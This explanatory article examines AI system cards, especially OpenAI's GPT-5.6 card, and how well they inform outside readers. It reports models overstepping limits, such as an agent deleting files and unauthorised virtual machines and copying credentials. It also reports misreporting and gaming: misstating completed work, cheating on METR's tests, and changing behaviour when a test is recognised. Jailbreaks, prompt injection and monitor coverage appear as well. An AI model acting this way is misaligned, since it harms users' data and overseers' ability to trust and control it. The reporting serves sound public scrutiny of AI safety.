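# System cards: what AI companies' safety reports tell outside readers about model risks

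## What a system card is and whom it is meant to inform

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about a model or product, usually when releasing it. It covers the safety tests the developer ran, the safeguards it added and its reasons for the release. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes the card for its GPT-5.6 models as "a detailed report of the work we did to understand and mitigate" their safety risks before deployment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes similar cards. Some laws now require such reports.

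System cards go by several names. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, notes that people often use an earlier term, "model card", for the same documents. Strictly, a model is the trained program, and a system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as filters, standing instructions and monitoring. In practice, most cards mix the two. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that Google prefers "model card" and that Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", which serve much the same purpose for its Copilot products.

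### From model cards to system cards

Model cards came before system cards. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed that anyone releasing a machine learning model should attach a one- or two-page record of what the model is for, how well it works and for whom it works badly. They were responding to developers releasing classifiers that made far more mistakes on some people than on others, a pattern that came to light only once the software was in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face.

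Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The intended uses include adding cartoon smiles to pictures and describing images to blind people. The card rules out reading emotions, because the people who labelled the photos judged only how a face looked. The results are split by age and gender. When the program reported a smile on an older man, it was wrong much more often than with other groups. Mitchell and colleagues also warned that the tests did not cover race or skin type. Someone building a photo app could read the card in a few minutes and decide whether to use the program.

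"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty, and that cards are unlikely to be standardised well enough soon to prevent misleading ones. It recommends outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shifted the focus from individual models to whole products. Its *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a prototype card for the Instagram feed, which ranks unseen posts from the accounts a person follows by how likely that person is to be interested in them. Meta argued that model cards could not explain this, because the same image classifier might flag harmful content in one system and recommend posts in another. The company hoped that "experts and nonexperts" alike could understand the card, but acknowledged that changing a single word can make a simplified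 explanation false, that the systems keep changing after publication, and that too much detail could help attackers. Meta went on to publish 22 cards, according to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, all aimed at general users.

OpenAI adopted the term "system card" and shifted the focus towards dangerous capabilities. Its card for GPT-4, appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), cites both model cards and system cards as inspiration. The card still covers bias and invented facts, and much of the rest concerns what a malicious user, or the model itself, might do. OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts to test the model. Those assessing the risks from nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons asked GPT-4 and search engines the same questions, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, without loss of accuracy. They could not get it to design new biochemical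 substances. Cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain some flaws in computer code but was poor at writing attacks that exploit them.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found it ineffective. (In these tests, the model got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, which later made headlines.) The GPT-4 system card says the center never had the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills, so the reassuring result was for a somewhat weaker model than the one the public received.

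*EvalCards* (2025) points out that the 2019 template has a heading for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations or risk assessments. "System card" has therefore come to cover two different things: Meta's explanations of why a post appears in a feed, and OpenAI's account of what a model could do if misused. Anthropic's cards follow OpenAI's pattern, which is the kind that now makes news.

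### The vocabulary of a current card

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which those rules require stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws, and ways to exploit them, across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework required safeguards even for use inside the company, so OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model and set up monitoring that alerts staff who can halt a job. Anthropic's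 CB-1 threshold covers models that could substantially help a person with only basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon of a known type. On its Transparency Hub, a website with plain-language summaries of its cards, Anthropic (2026) treats even its small, fast model, Claude Haiku 5.5, as having reached CB-1, and it releases the model with corresponding automated filters.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5, working as a coding assistant, 61 requests that break the company's rules, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Anthropic ran each request ten times. Haiku refused 84.3% of the prohibited requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones. The permitted requests matter because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on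 the prohibited ones.

In red teaming, testers try to make a model fail or cause harm so that the developer can fix the faults. One of GPT-4's testers connected the model to a literature search, a web search and a tool that checks chemical suppliers, then asked for an alternative to a leukaemia drug that could be bought. GPT-4 found some, and the tester ordered one. It arrived at the tester's home, although the supplier had insisted on a university or laboratory address. OpenAI now automates part of this work with models that write hostile prompts.

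Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make its behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that some models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. OpenAI looks for something close to this in Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, by counting passages about how the model will be graded or monitored. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised that section to stress that it measures only what the model writes down. The company also added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

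### Readers outside the company

An outside reader is anyone who does not work for the developer, and these readers have very little in common. Mitchell and colleagues' paper on model cards listed seven groups who might want one, from machine learning practitioners to "impacted individuals", who could use a card to pursue remedies. The list did not include journalists, which made sense for a model like the smile detector the paper used as an example.

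Researchers want enough detail about a test's method to repeat the test or dispute it. Anthropic's check for political even-handedness is a fairly good example. The company has made the test public. It consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political sides. Researchers can rerun it or object that another Claude model does the grading.

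Business customers are choosing a product and may have to defend the choice. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) describes compliance teams using such documentation to judge whether a planned use fits company policy or the law. For example, a firm might want an AI assistant to read its staff's email, but attackers can hide instructions in a message, which is called prompt injection. On one benchmark, the chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 7.1% against Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against the larger Claude Opus 5.5. When Haiku operated a computer through its screen, the figure was 24.4%. The firm could respond by paying for the larger model or by not letting the smaller one operate a computer this way.

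Regulators want to know whether a company followed its own framework. They also need to compare companies, which is hard when every card is organized differently. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that model cards vary dramatically in length and scope, even within one platform, and that major model updates rarely lead to an updated card. It describes many system cards as "high-level but not actionable".

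Journalists look for what has changed and whether it matters. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. That is news, but the two ratings alone don't show how large the change is. Reporters also pass on a shorter or more critical version of the cards to their own readers.

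Ordinary users mostly need to know what could go wrong for them. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects without giving it internet access, and it gave more correct answers than its predecessor but also slightly more wrong ones. For someone who relies on a chatbot for facts, that result is probably more useful than anything about weapons thresholds. Most users, officials and reporters are non-expert readers, meaning they have no training in machine learning.

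### Four tests of disclosure

*Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, addressed a similar problem with research data. It said that "mere disclosure of data has very little value" and that data must be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable. System cards can be judged by the same four requirements.

- Can the intended readers *find* the information? It has to sit somewhere they can readily locate it.
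- Can they *understand* it? What is clear to a specialist in one field may mean nothing to a specialist in another, so the writer has to know the audience.
- Can they *check* it? Readers should be able to tell evidence from speculation, and to judge how competent the source is and what interests it has.
- Can they *act* on it? The Royal Society was thinking mainly of scientists reusing data. For a card, acting might mean choosing another model, tightening a rule or double-checking an answer.

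In *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2024), including Margaret Mitchell, reach similar conclusions from inside the field. They ask that AI documentation be comparable, legible, actionable and robust. "Legible" and "actionable" match the second and fourth questions, and comparability helps with checking. "Robust" means kept up to date, a requirement missing from the Royal Society's list. Updates matter for system cards. For example, nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the original run.

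A figure in a public summary can be easy to find and read but hard for a non-expert to assess. Anthropic's public summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 gives the model's score on a "capability index", which combines many tests, as 167.93, against 169.12 for Claude Opus 5.5. Any reader can see that one number is smaller, but the passage does not give a scale, a margin of error or a score that would be worrying. A non-expert therefore cannot tell whether the gap is trivial or large, and has nothing to check or act on.

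Plain wording can also fail to inform readers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which examined cards for models that anyone can download, found that safety sections often rely on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content". Readers can understand that warning, but without the tests behind it or the conditions under which the safeguards fail, they cannot check it or plan around it.

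The tests also conflict with each other. Chmielinski and colleagues observe that heavy technical detail shuts out lay readers but leaving it out frustrates experts, and that a very long document is harder to act on. They suggest separate versions for separate audiences, and the companies have begun to write them. Examples include the Transparency Hub and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a web page that repeats the seven opening points of the Astra card almost exactly. In the card, the point about Astra's better alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) ends by directing readers to the limits that evaluation awareness puts on the results. The overview omits that sentence. OpenAI revised the card's alignment section after release, so the sentence may be a late addition that never reached the overview, but someone who reads only the overview still misses the caveat.

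Checking is the hardest of the four for non-experts. The Royal Society acknowledged that only an expert can really judge whether a source is scientifically competent, and that everyone else, including scientists from other fields, has to rely on peer review. Most readers of a system card therefore have to check whether someone competent and independent has reviewed it.

### Disclosure and public education

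Disclosure means publishing information about a risk. Public education about risk is a deliberate effort to give people the background and judgment to understand it. Publishing the 84.3% refusal rate is disclosure. To understand that figure, a person would need to know that Anthropic measured the model without the extra safeguards in its products, and have some idea of how much harm could result from the 15.7% of cases in which the model did not refuse.

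The line between disclosure and teaching is not always sharp. Anthropic's summaries, for example, briefly explain what an AI agent is and how prompt injection works. But teaching takes much more work than publishing. The Royal Society judged that making data usable for non-specialists takes far more effort than sharing it with fellow specialists. *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), a blog post by a member of its working group, states that large-scale disclosure cannot usually meet the four criteria, and puts the cost of preparing data properly at between 1 and 10% of research funding.

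In its 2022 announcement, Meta wrote that it was important "to educate our users" about how its systems work. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.6 card more narrowly, as an account of the company's own safety work.

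## What one system card contains: OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, dated 9 July 2026, covers three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The 80-page card begins with everyday problems, such as models writing abusive text, and ends with the safeguards against using the models for terrorism or large cyberattacks.

### The opening points and the training data

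The card opens with what OpenAI calls the "six most important things" to know. Briefly, the models are better at cybersecurity work than earlier ones but fall short of OpenAI's highest risk level; Sol's filters block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity; several layers of safeguards surround the models; an attacker would have to get past a whole chain of barriers to cause severe harm; OpenAI tested the safeguards harder than for any earlier release; and wide access helps the people who defend software. (The first point also warns that GPT-5.6, working as a coding agent, goes beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor.)

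These points mostly explain why OpenAI thought it could release the models. They leave out health advice, invented facts and bias, which most users are more likely to run into. The "ten times" figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say how much of the blocked activity was harmful. OpenAI concedes that the filters get in the way of some legitimate users, who can retry their request on a weaker model.

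The system card describes the training data in one paragraph. OpenAI lists public internet pages, material from partner organisations, and information from users, trainers and researchers. It filters this data to reduce personal information and uses classifiers to help keep out harmful material, such as sexual content involving minors. The paragraph does not name any datasets or give amounts, dates or languages, so a novelist cannot tell from it whether the model was trained on her books, and a doctor cannot tell how recent its medical sources are. The models' intended uses, a central part of the model cards that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, appear in a footnote that refers readers to OpenAI's usage policies.

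### Disallowed content

The first tests measure how well the models follow OpenAI's content policies in eight categories, including hate, self-harm and gore. OpenAI collected difficult examples from real conversations, mostly ones that its existing models handled badly. Each model's score is the share of its answers to these examples that stay within policy. On gore, Sol scored 0.708 and Luna 0.585, compared with 0.800 for GPT-5.5.

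OpenAI picked the prompts for their difficulty and ran the test without the filters that surround the model in ChatGPT, so the result doesn't mean that Sol gets gore wrong three times in ten in ordinary use. The scores are useful only for comparing models on the same prompts. OpenAI warns against comparing them with scores in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and prompts keep changing.

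The July card has no separate results for teenagers. OpenAI added some on 6 August, in an update covering new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. On conversations about eating disorders, the new Sol scored 0.808, against 0.635 for the model it replaced. OpenAI reports "gains" in two other categories but states in the next sentence that it found no statistically significant differences, so the higher score on eating disorders may not reflect a real improvement.

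### Deployment simulation

Hard prompts can't show how often something will go wrong in ordinary use. For that, OpenAI uses a newer method called deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with the new model before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how they and others at OpenAI do this:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information.
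2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, deleting the old model's reply and everything that followed.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model grades every reply for the known kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

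For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with Sol and forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would break the harassment policy. It also expected forbidden sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. That is a large increase, but such content would still be rare, at about one reply in 1,400. OpenAI used a fairly loose test of statistical significance and did not adjust for running it many times, so ten comparisons would produce roughly one false alarm even if nothing had changed.

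The evidence for the method is good but mixed. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases to check whether each method had predicted if a kind of forbidden content would become more or less common. For the kinds whose real frequency had changed by at least half, simulation was right 92% of the time. The hard prompts, which are the test behind the card's first table, were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

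However, simulation was not clearly more accurate than a forecast of no change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. Its worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The simulation forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

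The method also covers only part of what people do with the models, because the study left out business accounts, the Codex coding tool, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and anyone who had opted out of sharing data. It also provides little information about very rare events. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a more accessible account of the same work, puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A terrorist's request for help would almost certainly be rarer than that, so red teaming is still necessary.

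One advantage is that models seldom recognise the replayed conversations as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, the model classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, along with 5.4% of the real ones and nearly all of the examples from some traditional evaluations.

The fifth step matters most to outside readers because it shows them whether a company's forecasts were right. OpenAI skipped it in the GPT-5.6 card because its method had changed too much since the GPT-5.5 card for a fair comparison of the old forecasts with what happened. It promised to make this a priority in future. Outsiders can't do the check themselves because, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog, they generally have no access to the private conversations. They could run a rougher version on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. OpenAI's forecasts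 from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from its recent private data.

### Attacks, health and invented facts

The next tests cover deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse. OpenAI simulates attackers who adapt over a long conversation, and it shows the results only as a chart, which it calls "directional rather than definitive". The results are clearer for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. Sol resisted every attack hidden in connected services such as email. It resisted 91% of those hidden in search results and other tools, up from about 70% for GPT-5.4.

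A perfect score here means that Sol withstood the attacks OpenAI already knew about. On 3 August, OpenAI updated the web version of the card with a test that used GPT-Red, a model it trained to invent new attacks. Copies of the card saved in July do not include this test.

The health section uses HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of the kinds of tasks clinicians bring to a chatbot. Graders give points for meeting a list of criteria, so longer answers tend to score higher simply because they include more. OpenAI corrects for this by subtracting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Sol's answers averaged 3,228 characters, which lowered its score from 64.1 to 60.5. GPT-5.5 scored 51.8 after the same correction, so a non-expert can fairly conclude that Sol is better at these tasks than its predecessor. The 60.5 measures how well the answers met the criteria, adjusted for length,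 and doesn't mean that 60% of the advice is right or that the rest is dangerous.

The card also reports results from long conversations with simulated users in distress. Sol's messages followed OpenAI's mental health policy 99.1% of the time, up from 82.0% for GPT-5.5. On self-harm, the figure was 85.6%, slightly below GPT-5.5's and well below GPT-5.4's 97.7%. OpenAI made these conversations deliberately difficult, so the scores are a poor guide to typical chats. Still, a family worried about a vulnerable relative would want to know why the self-harm score fell, and OpenAI publishes the table without discussing it.

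To measure hallucinations, or invented facts, OpenAI tests its models on conversations in which users had reported an error. Sol made slightly fewer mistakes than GPT-5.5 and was much less likely to repeat the reported one. Because earlier models had made errors in all of these conversations, the test can't measure how often ChatGPT misinforms people in general.

### Alignment, metagaming and bias

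The alignment section covers misbehaviour that nobody is trying to provoke. OpenAI again used deployment simulation, and forecast that in ChatGPT Sol would misrepresent what work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. The finding about coding agents came from a similar simulation of OpenAI staff's coding sessions. The section also includes tests of whether another model can detect misbehaviour by reading Sol's reasoning, and of how much Sol can control what that reasoning looks like.

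The next part is unusually candid and covers what OpenAI calls "metagaming", the same reasoning about graders and monitors that it counts in Astra's chain of thought. Here OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to count it, and found more in Sol than in GPT-5.5 on a suite of alignment tests. The difference was most noticeable on impossible coding tasks. There was hardly any metagaming in simulated deployment.

Metagaming can distort a result in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects a grader, or carelessly because it thinks nothing in the test is real. OpenAI suggests treating affected tests much like those whose questions the model had already seen in training. The count covers only written reasoning, so a drop is hard to interpret. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43%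 for an early version of GPT-5.5. Sol may be less aware of tests, or its awareness may just be harder to see.

The report's half-page section on bias describes a test in which a user gives a name that is more common among men or among women, such as Brian or Ashley, and then asks for something like a fairy tale. GPT-4o rates how far the answers differ in harmful, stereotyped ways. The prompts are about ten times more likely than normal ones to bring out bias, so OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the effect in ordinary use. The test covers only gender, not race, age or disability. The text also refers readers to the wrong chart for the result, one that shows hallucinations.

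### How four biology tests led to a "High" rating

More than half of the card concerns OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives "novices", people with a basic technical background, meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A "Critical" model could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making one without human help.

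OpenAI can't test this directly by asking novices to make a weapon. It reasons that one of the main obstacles for a novice is laboratory skill, especially working out why an experiment failed, so it tests the models' knowledge of these skills. For each test it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, here based on the performance of human experts. The card gives the following results for the best-scoring GPT-5.6 model.

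| Test | Task | Expert threshold | Best score | Above threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions about laboratory problems, some with images | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) | Yes |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 questions on how to fix a faulty version of a published procedure | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) | No |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | 84.1% (Terra) | Yes |
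| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions about errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) | Yes |

The virology threshold is harder to reach than it looks because of how the test is scored. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model must pick out every true one and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, since even four statements allow sixteen combinations. SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the questions, gave them to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. An expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded up to 31% and used to represent the 80th percentile. Sol scored 55.5%, far above most of the virologists.

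On the protocol test, the model has to explain in its own words how to repair the procedure. Sol scored 43.5%, equivalent to 47 correct answers out of 108, and would have needed 59 to pass. OpenAI set the passing threshold at 54%, the 80th percentile score among 19 scientists with PhDs.

Three of the four results are above their thresholds, and OpenAI treats all three models as High "precautionarily". The GPT-5.6 card contains no rule for combining the results, but in August OpenAI justified skipping a different biology test by citing a "majority rule". Under the framework itself, the scores are one part of a broader judgment, along with other evidence such as how reliable each test is.

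The thresholds involve a lot of judgment. The tacit knowledge score counts every refusal as a correct answer, so that OpenAI doesn't underestimate a model that knows the answer but declines to give it. That is sensible, but it can decide the result. The adjustment raised GPT-5.4's score from 65% to 83.8%, and Terra passed by the equivalent of two or three questions.

The human comparisons have also changed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published eleven months earlier, gives two expert scores for the protocol test, a consensus score of 54% and a median of 42%. Sol would have narrowly passed if the median were the standard. For the virology test, the same document uses a human average of 40%.

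The scores are good evidence that the models can answer written questions about failed experiments, often better than specialists can. No novice took part in any of the four tests, so the scores don't show that an untrained person could follow the advice at a laboratory bench, get hold of the materials or avoid detection. A "wet-lab uplift study", which measures how much a model helps people with real laboratory work, would give more direct evidence, and OpenAI says that further studies of this kind might change its conclusion. The "High" rating is best read as a decision about which safeguards the models need, rather than an estimate of how likely an attack is.

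The scores may also understate what the models can do. OpenAI describes them as a lower bound because better prompting, extra training or longer runs could bring out abilities that its testers missed. SecureBio, which ran its own tests, concluded that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some users, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, although it found weaknesses in the model's judgment.

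Three further tests check for the Critical level, and Sol scored below OpenAI's threshold for concern on all of them. In one, the model designs DNA sequences that bind to particular proteins. OpenAI would be concerned if the model's designs beat those of a free existing tool 90% of the time, and Sol's designs did so 13.7% of the time.

### Cybersecurity and self-improvement

In cybersecurity, the reasoning is similar but the evidence is less clear. One test for the High level is a set of 63 hacking puzzles that OpenAI chose because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved them. Sol scored 96.7%. The test is now "saturated", meaning it is so easy that it no longer separates strong models from one another.

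To rule out the Critical level, OpenAI gave Sol several days to look for flaws in widely used software, including web browsers. Sol found real memory errors and built parts of attacks but never produced a complete, working attack. OpenAI counts this as evidence against a Critical rating. The failure is weaker evidence against that rating than a success would have been for it, because Sol might have succeeded with more time or better tools.

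The self-improvement category covers how much the models could speed up AI research. A model at the High level would be like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. In one of the five relevant tests, the models looked for the causes of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. Sol and Terra did better than earlier models but solved only some of the bugs. The report's text gives no numerical threshold for any of the five tests, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's judgment that the results together fall short of High.

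### Outside testers and safeguards

Outside testers supply some of the card's clearest findings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Sol on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small business networks with weak security, once it was inside the network and someone had told it to attack. A non-expert who runs a small firm can understand and act on that finding. The institute cautions that real networks are larger and more complicated than its simulations.

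Readers see most of these findings through OpenAI's summaries, but OpenAI links to the full report from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own. When METR tested Sol, the model cheated unusually often, for example by exploiting bugs in the test, so METR decided that the result was not a reliable measure of Sol's abilities. OpenAI says that training the model to be persistent may have caused the cheating.

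The last part of the card describes the safeguards. OpenAI trains the models to refuse dangerous requests. Separate classifiers flag conversations about biology or hacking, and some of them monitor the activity inside Sol and Terra as the two models write. A second model reads the flagged conversations and blocks the most dangerous answers. OpenAI can also suspend accounts, and it gives approved researchers fuller access.

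On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. It missed about one in five of the cybersecurity cases, although the other layers might have stopped some of those. OpenAI gives no matching figure for how often the monitors block harmless requests.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many requests without adjustment. With blocking turned off, the best one let Sol complete 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks. Sol completed 10.0% with the first version of the safeguards and none after further fixes, though that last result applies only to this one jailbreak.

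The institute's tests of the safeguards help put that zero in context. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and it expects more testing to find similar ones. OpenAI says it has worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks the institute reported. The institute's results are on page 77. The summary at the front mentions the GPU hours and the outside testers but not these results, so someone who reads only the summary would probably be more reassured than someone who reads the whole report.

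OpenAI describes this part as a public summary of an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. It withholds its scenarios for new biological threats for the same reason. Withholding this information seems justified, but outsiders then can't fully check the company's decision that the safeguards are good enough.

### Comparing the card with others

It is hard to compare this card with the ones before and after it to see whether AI is getting riskier. OpenAI warns that it renamed some content categories and merged others, replaced its hacking puzzles and rebuilt the self-improvement tests. GPT-5.6 also scored lower than GPT-5.5 on two of the biology tests, which OpenAI attributes to possible saturation and noise. Sol scored 48.0% on one of them, TroubleshootingBench, and few non-experts would guess that a test can be saturated at that score.

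The August update has the same problem. In the introduction, OpenAI writes that it tests models at maximum effort to find an "upper bound" on their capabilities. Twelve pages later, it calls the results a "lower bound". Both terms can make sense, since OpenAI may mean that the results show the most a model does in its tests and that an attacker could get at least that much out of it, but a lay reader has no way of knowing that.

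System cards from different companies are more alike in the dangers they cover than in how they measure them. According to an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies' biology thresholds are typically slight variations on whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, is close to OpenAI's High threshold. But for prompt injection, Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, while OpenAI reports the share of attacks that the model resists, so a business choosing between the two companies couldn't compare those numbers directly.

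The ratings can also become outdated quickly. OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, less than eight weeks after the GPT-5.6 card. By then the company was already revising the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A reader returning to the July card will need to check which version of the framework "High" refers to.

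## A warning in the card and the users who lost files

The day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, Sol deleted most of the files on a startup founder's Mac. Other developers reported similar losses over the next few days, and journalists pointed out that OpenAI had described this sort of behaviour in the system card two weeks earlier. These developers were better placed than most readers to understand the warning, so the case shows that disclosure can fail even when a company publishes the relevant facts.

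### From the preview to the explanation

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June. At the US government's request, only a small group of trusted partners could use the models then. The general release came on 9 July, with an updated card. The relevant passages are worded the same in both versions, so the warning was public 13 days before the models were generally available.

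On the same day, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that gathers information from a person's connected apps and files and turns it into documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), it was available first in the Mac and Windows apps, to users on all tiers. GPT-5.6 would therefore be working with the files of many people who had never written code.

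Matt Shumer, who runs the AI startup OthersideAI, lost his files on 10 July, according to his 13 July post, which The Indian Express reproduces. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes a screenshot of the agent running "rm -rf", a command that permanently deletes files instead of moving them to the Trash.

On 13 July, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that Sol had deleted his production database, the live one that real users depend on. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, he had asked for sample data for testing on his own computer. The agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up command that empties the table of users and every table linked to it. The project's settings listed the live database's address as the test database's, so the command emptied the live database.

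A third developer, Joey Kudish, said that Sol finished his task correctly and then began a clean-up he had not requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete folder path to a subagent, a helper that takes on part of the work, and the subagent started deleting files from his home directory. Kudish had backups and recovered.

On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explained the file deletions in a post quoted by Willison (2026). He wrote that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions were most common when a user had turned on full-access mode and was running Codex without a sandbox or auto review. A sandbox is a sealed-off area that limits what an agent can touch. Auto review checks for high-risk actions and rejects them.

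Sottiaux also described the fault. HOME is a setting that tells programs where a user's personal folder is. Sol tried to point it at a temporary folder and then, in an "honest mistake", deleted the personal folder instead. (If the change of setting doesn't take effect, a command meant to clear the temporary folder will clear the real one.)

This fits what happened to Shumer but not what happened to Lemos's database. That had a different cause, although it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that Lemos was also using full-access mode.

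### Three passages in the card

The card's earliest warning, about coding agents, is on page 1, in the last sentence of the first summary point, after the material on cybersecurity. It mentions actions the user hadn't asked for, but not files, data or deletion, and ends with the reassurance that "absolute rates remain low".

Section 3.3, on page 10, is reassuring about data loss. OpenAI plants changes in a coding project, as if a user had made them, and tests whether the model can finish a task without overwriting them. It concludes that Sol "remains strong at avoiding data overwrites", with a score slightly below GPT-5.5's.

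The scores were 0.83 for Sol and 0.88 for GPT-5.5. If they are the share of runs in which the model left the planted changes alone, failures rose from 12 to 17 in every 100 runs, an increase of about 40%. The two models tied at 0.44 on a second measure, which also counts whether the model did the task correctly, so Sol must have done the task correctly more often in the runs where it avoided overwriting. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, a newsletter commentary on the preview, called the decline "a scary place to see performance going backwards".

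OpenAI had also changed how it tried to stop its models from overwriting users' work. It had released earlier models with extra instructions meant to prevent this. With GPT-5.6, it stopped relying on those instructions and tried to train the caution into the model, while also making the model more autonomous.

The clearest warning is in section 7.2, on pages 18 to 20. OpenAI writes that Sol tends to treat actions as allowed "unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited", and that this can occasionally lead it to delete important data. In one example from OpenAI's own staff, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that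 unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

In another example, a job couldn't read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden folders for saved login credentials and copied them to another machine. The user had asked it to keep the job running but hadn't authorised this.

OpenAI advises users to supervise the agent's work, particularly over long sessions. In the next sentence, it says the model has significantly sped up the company's own development.

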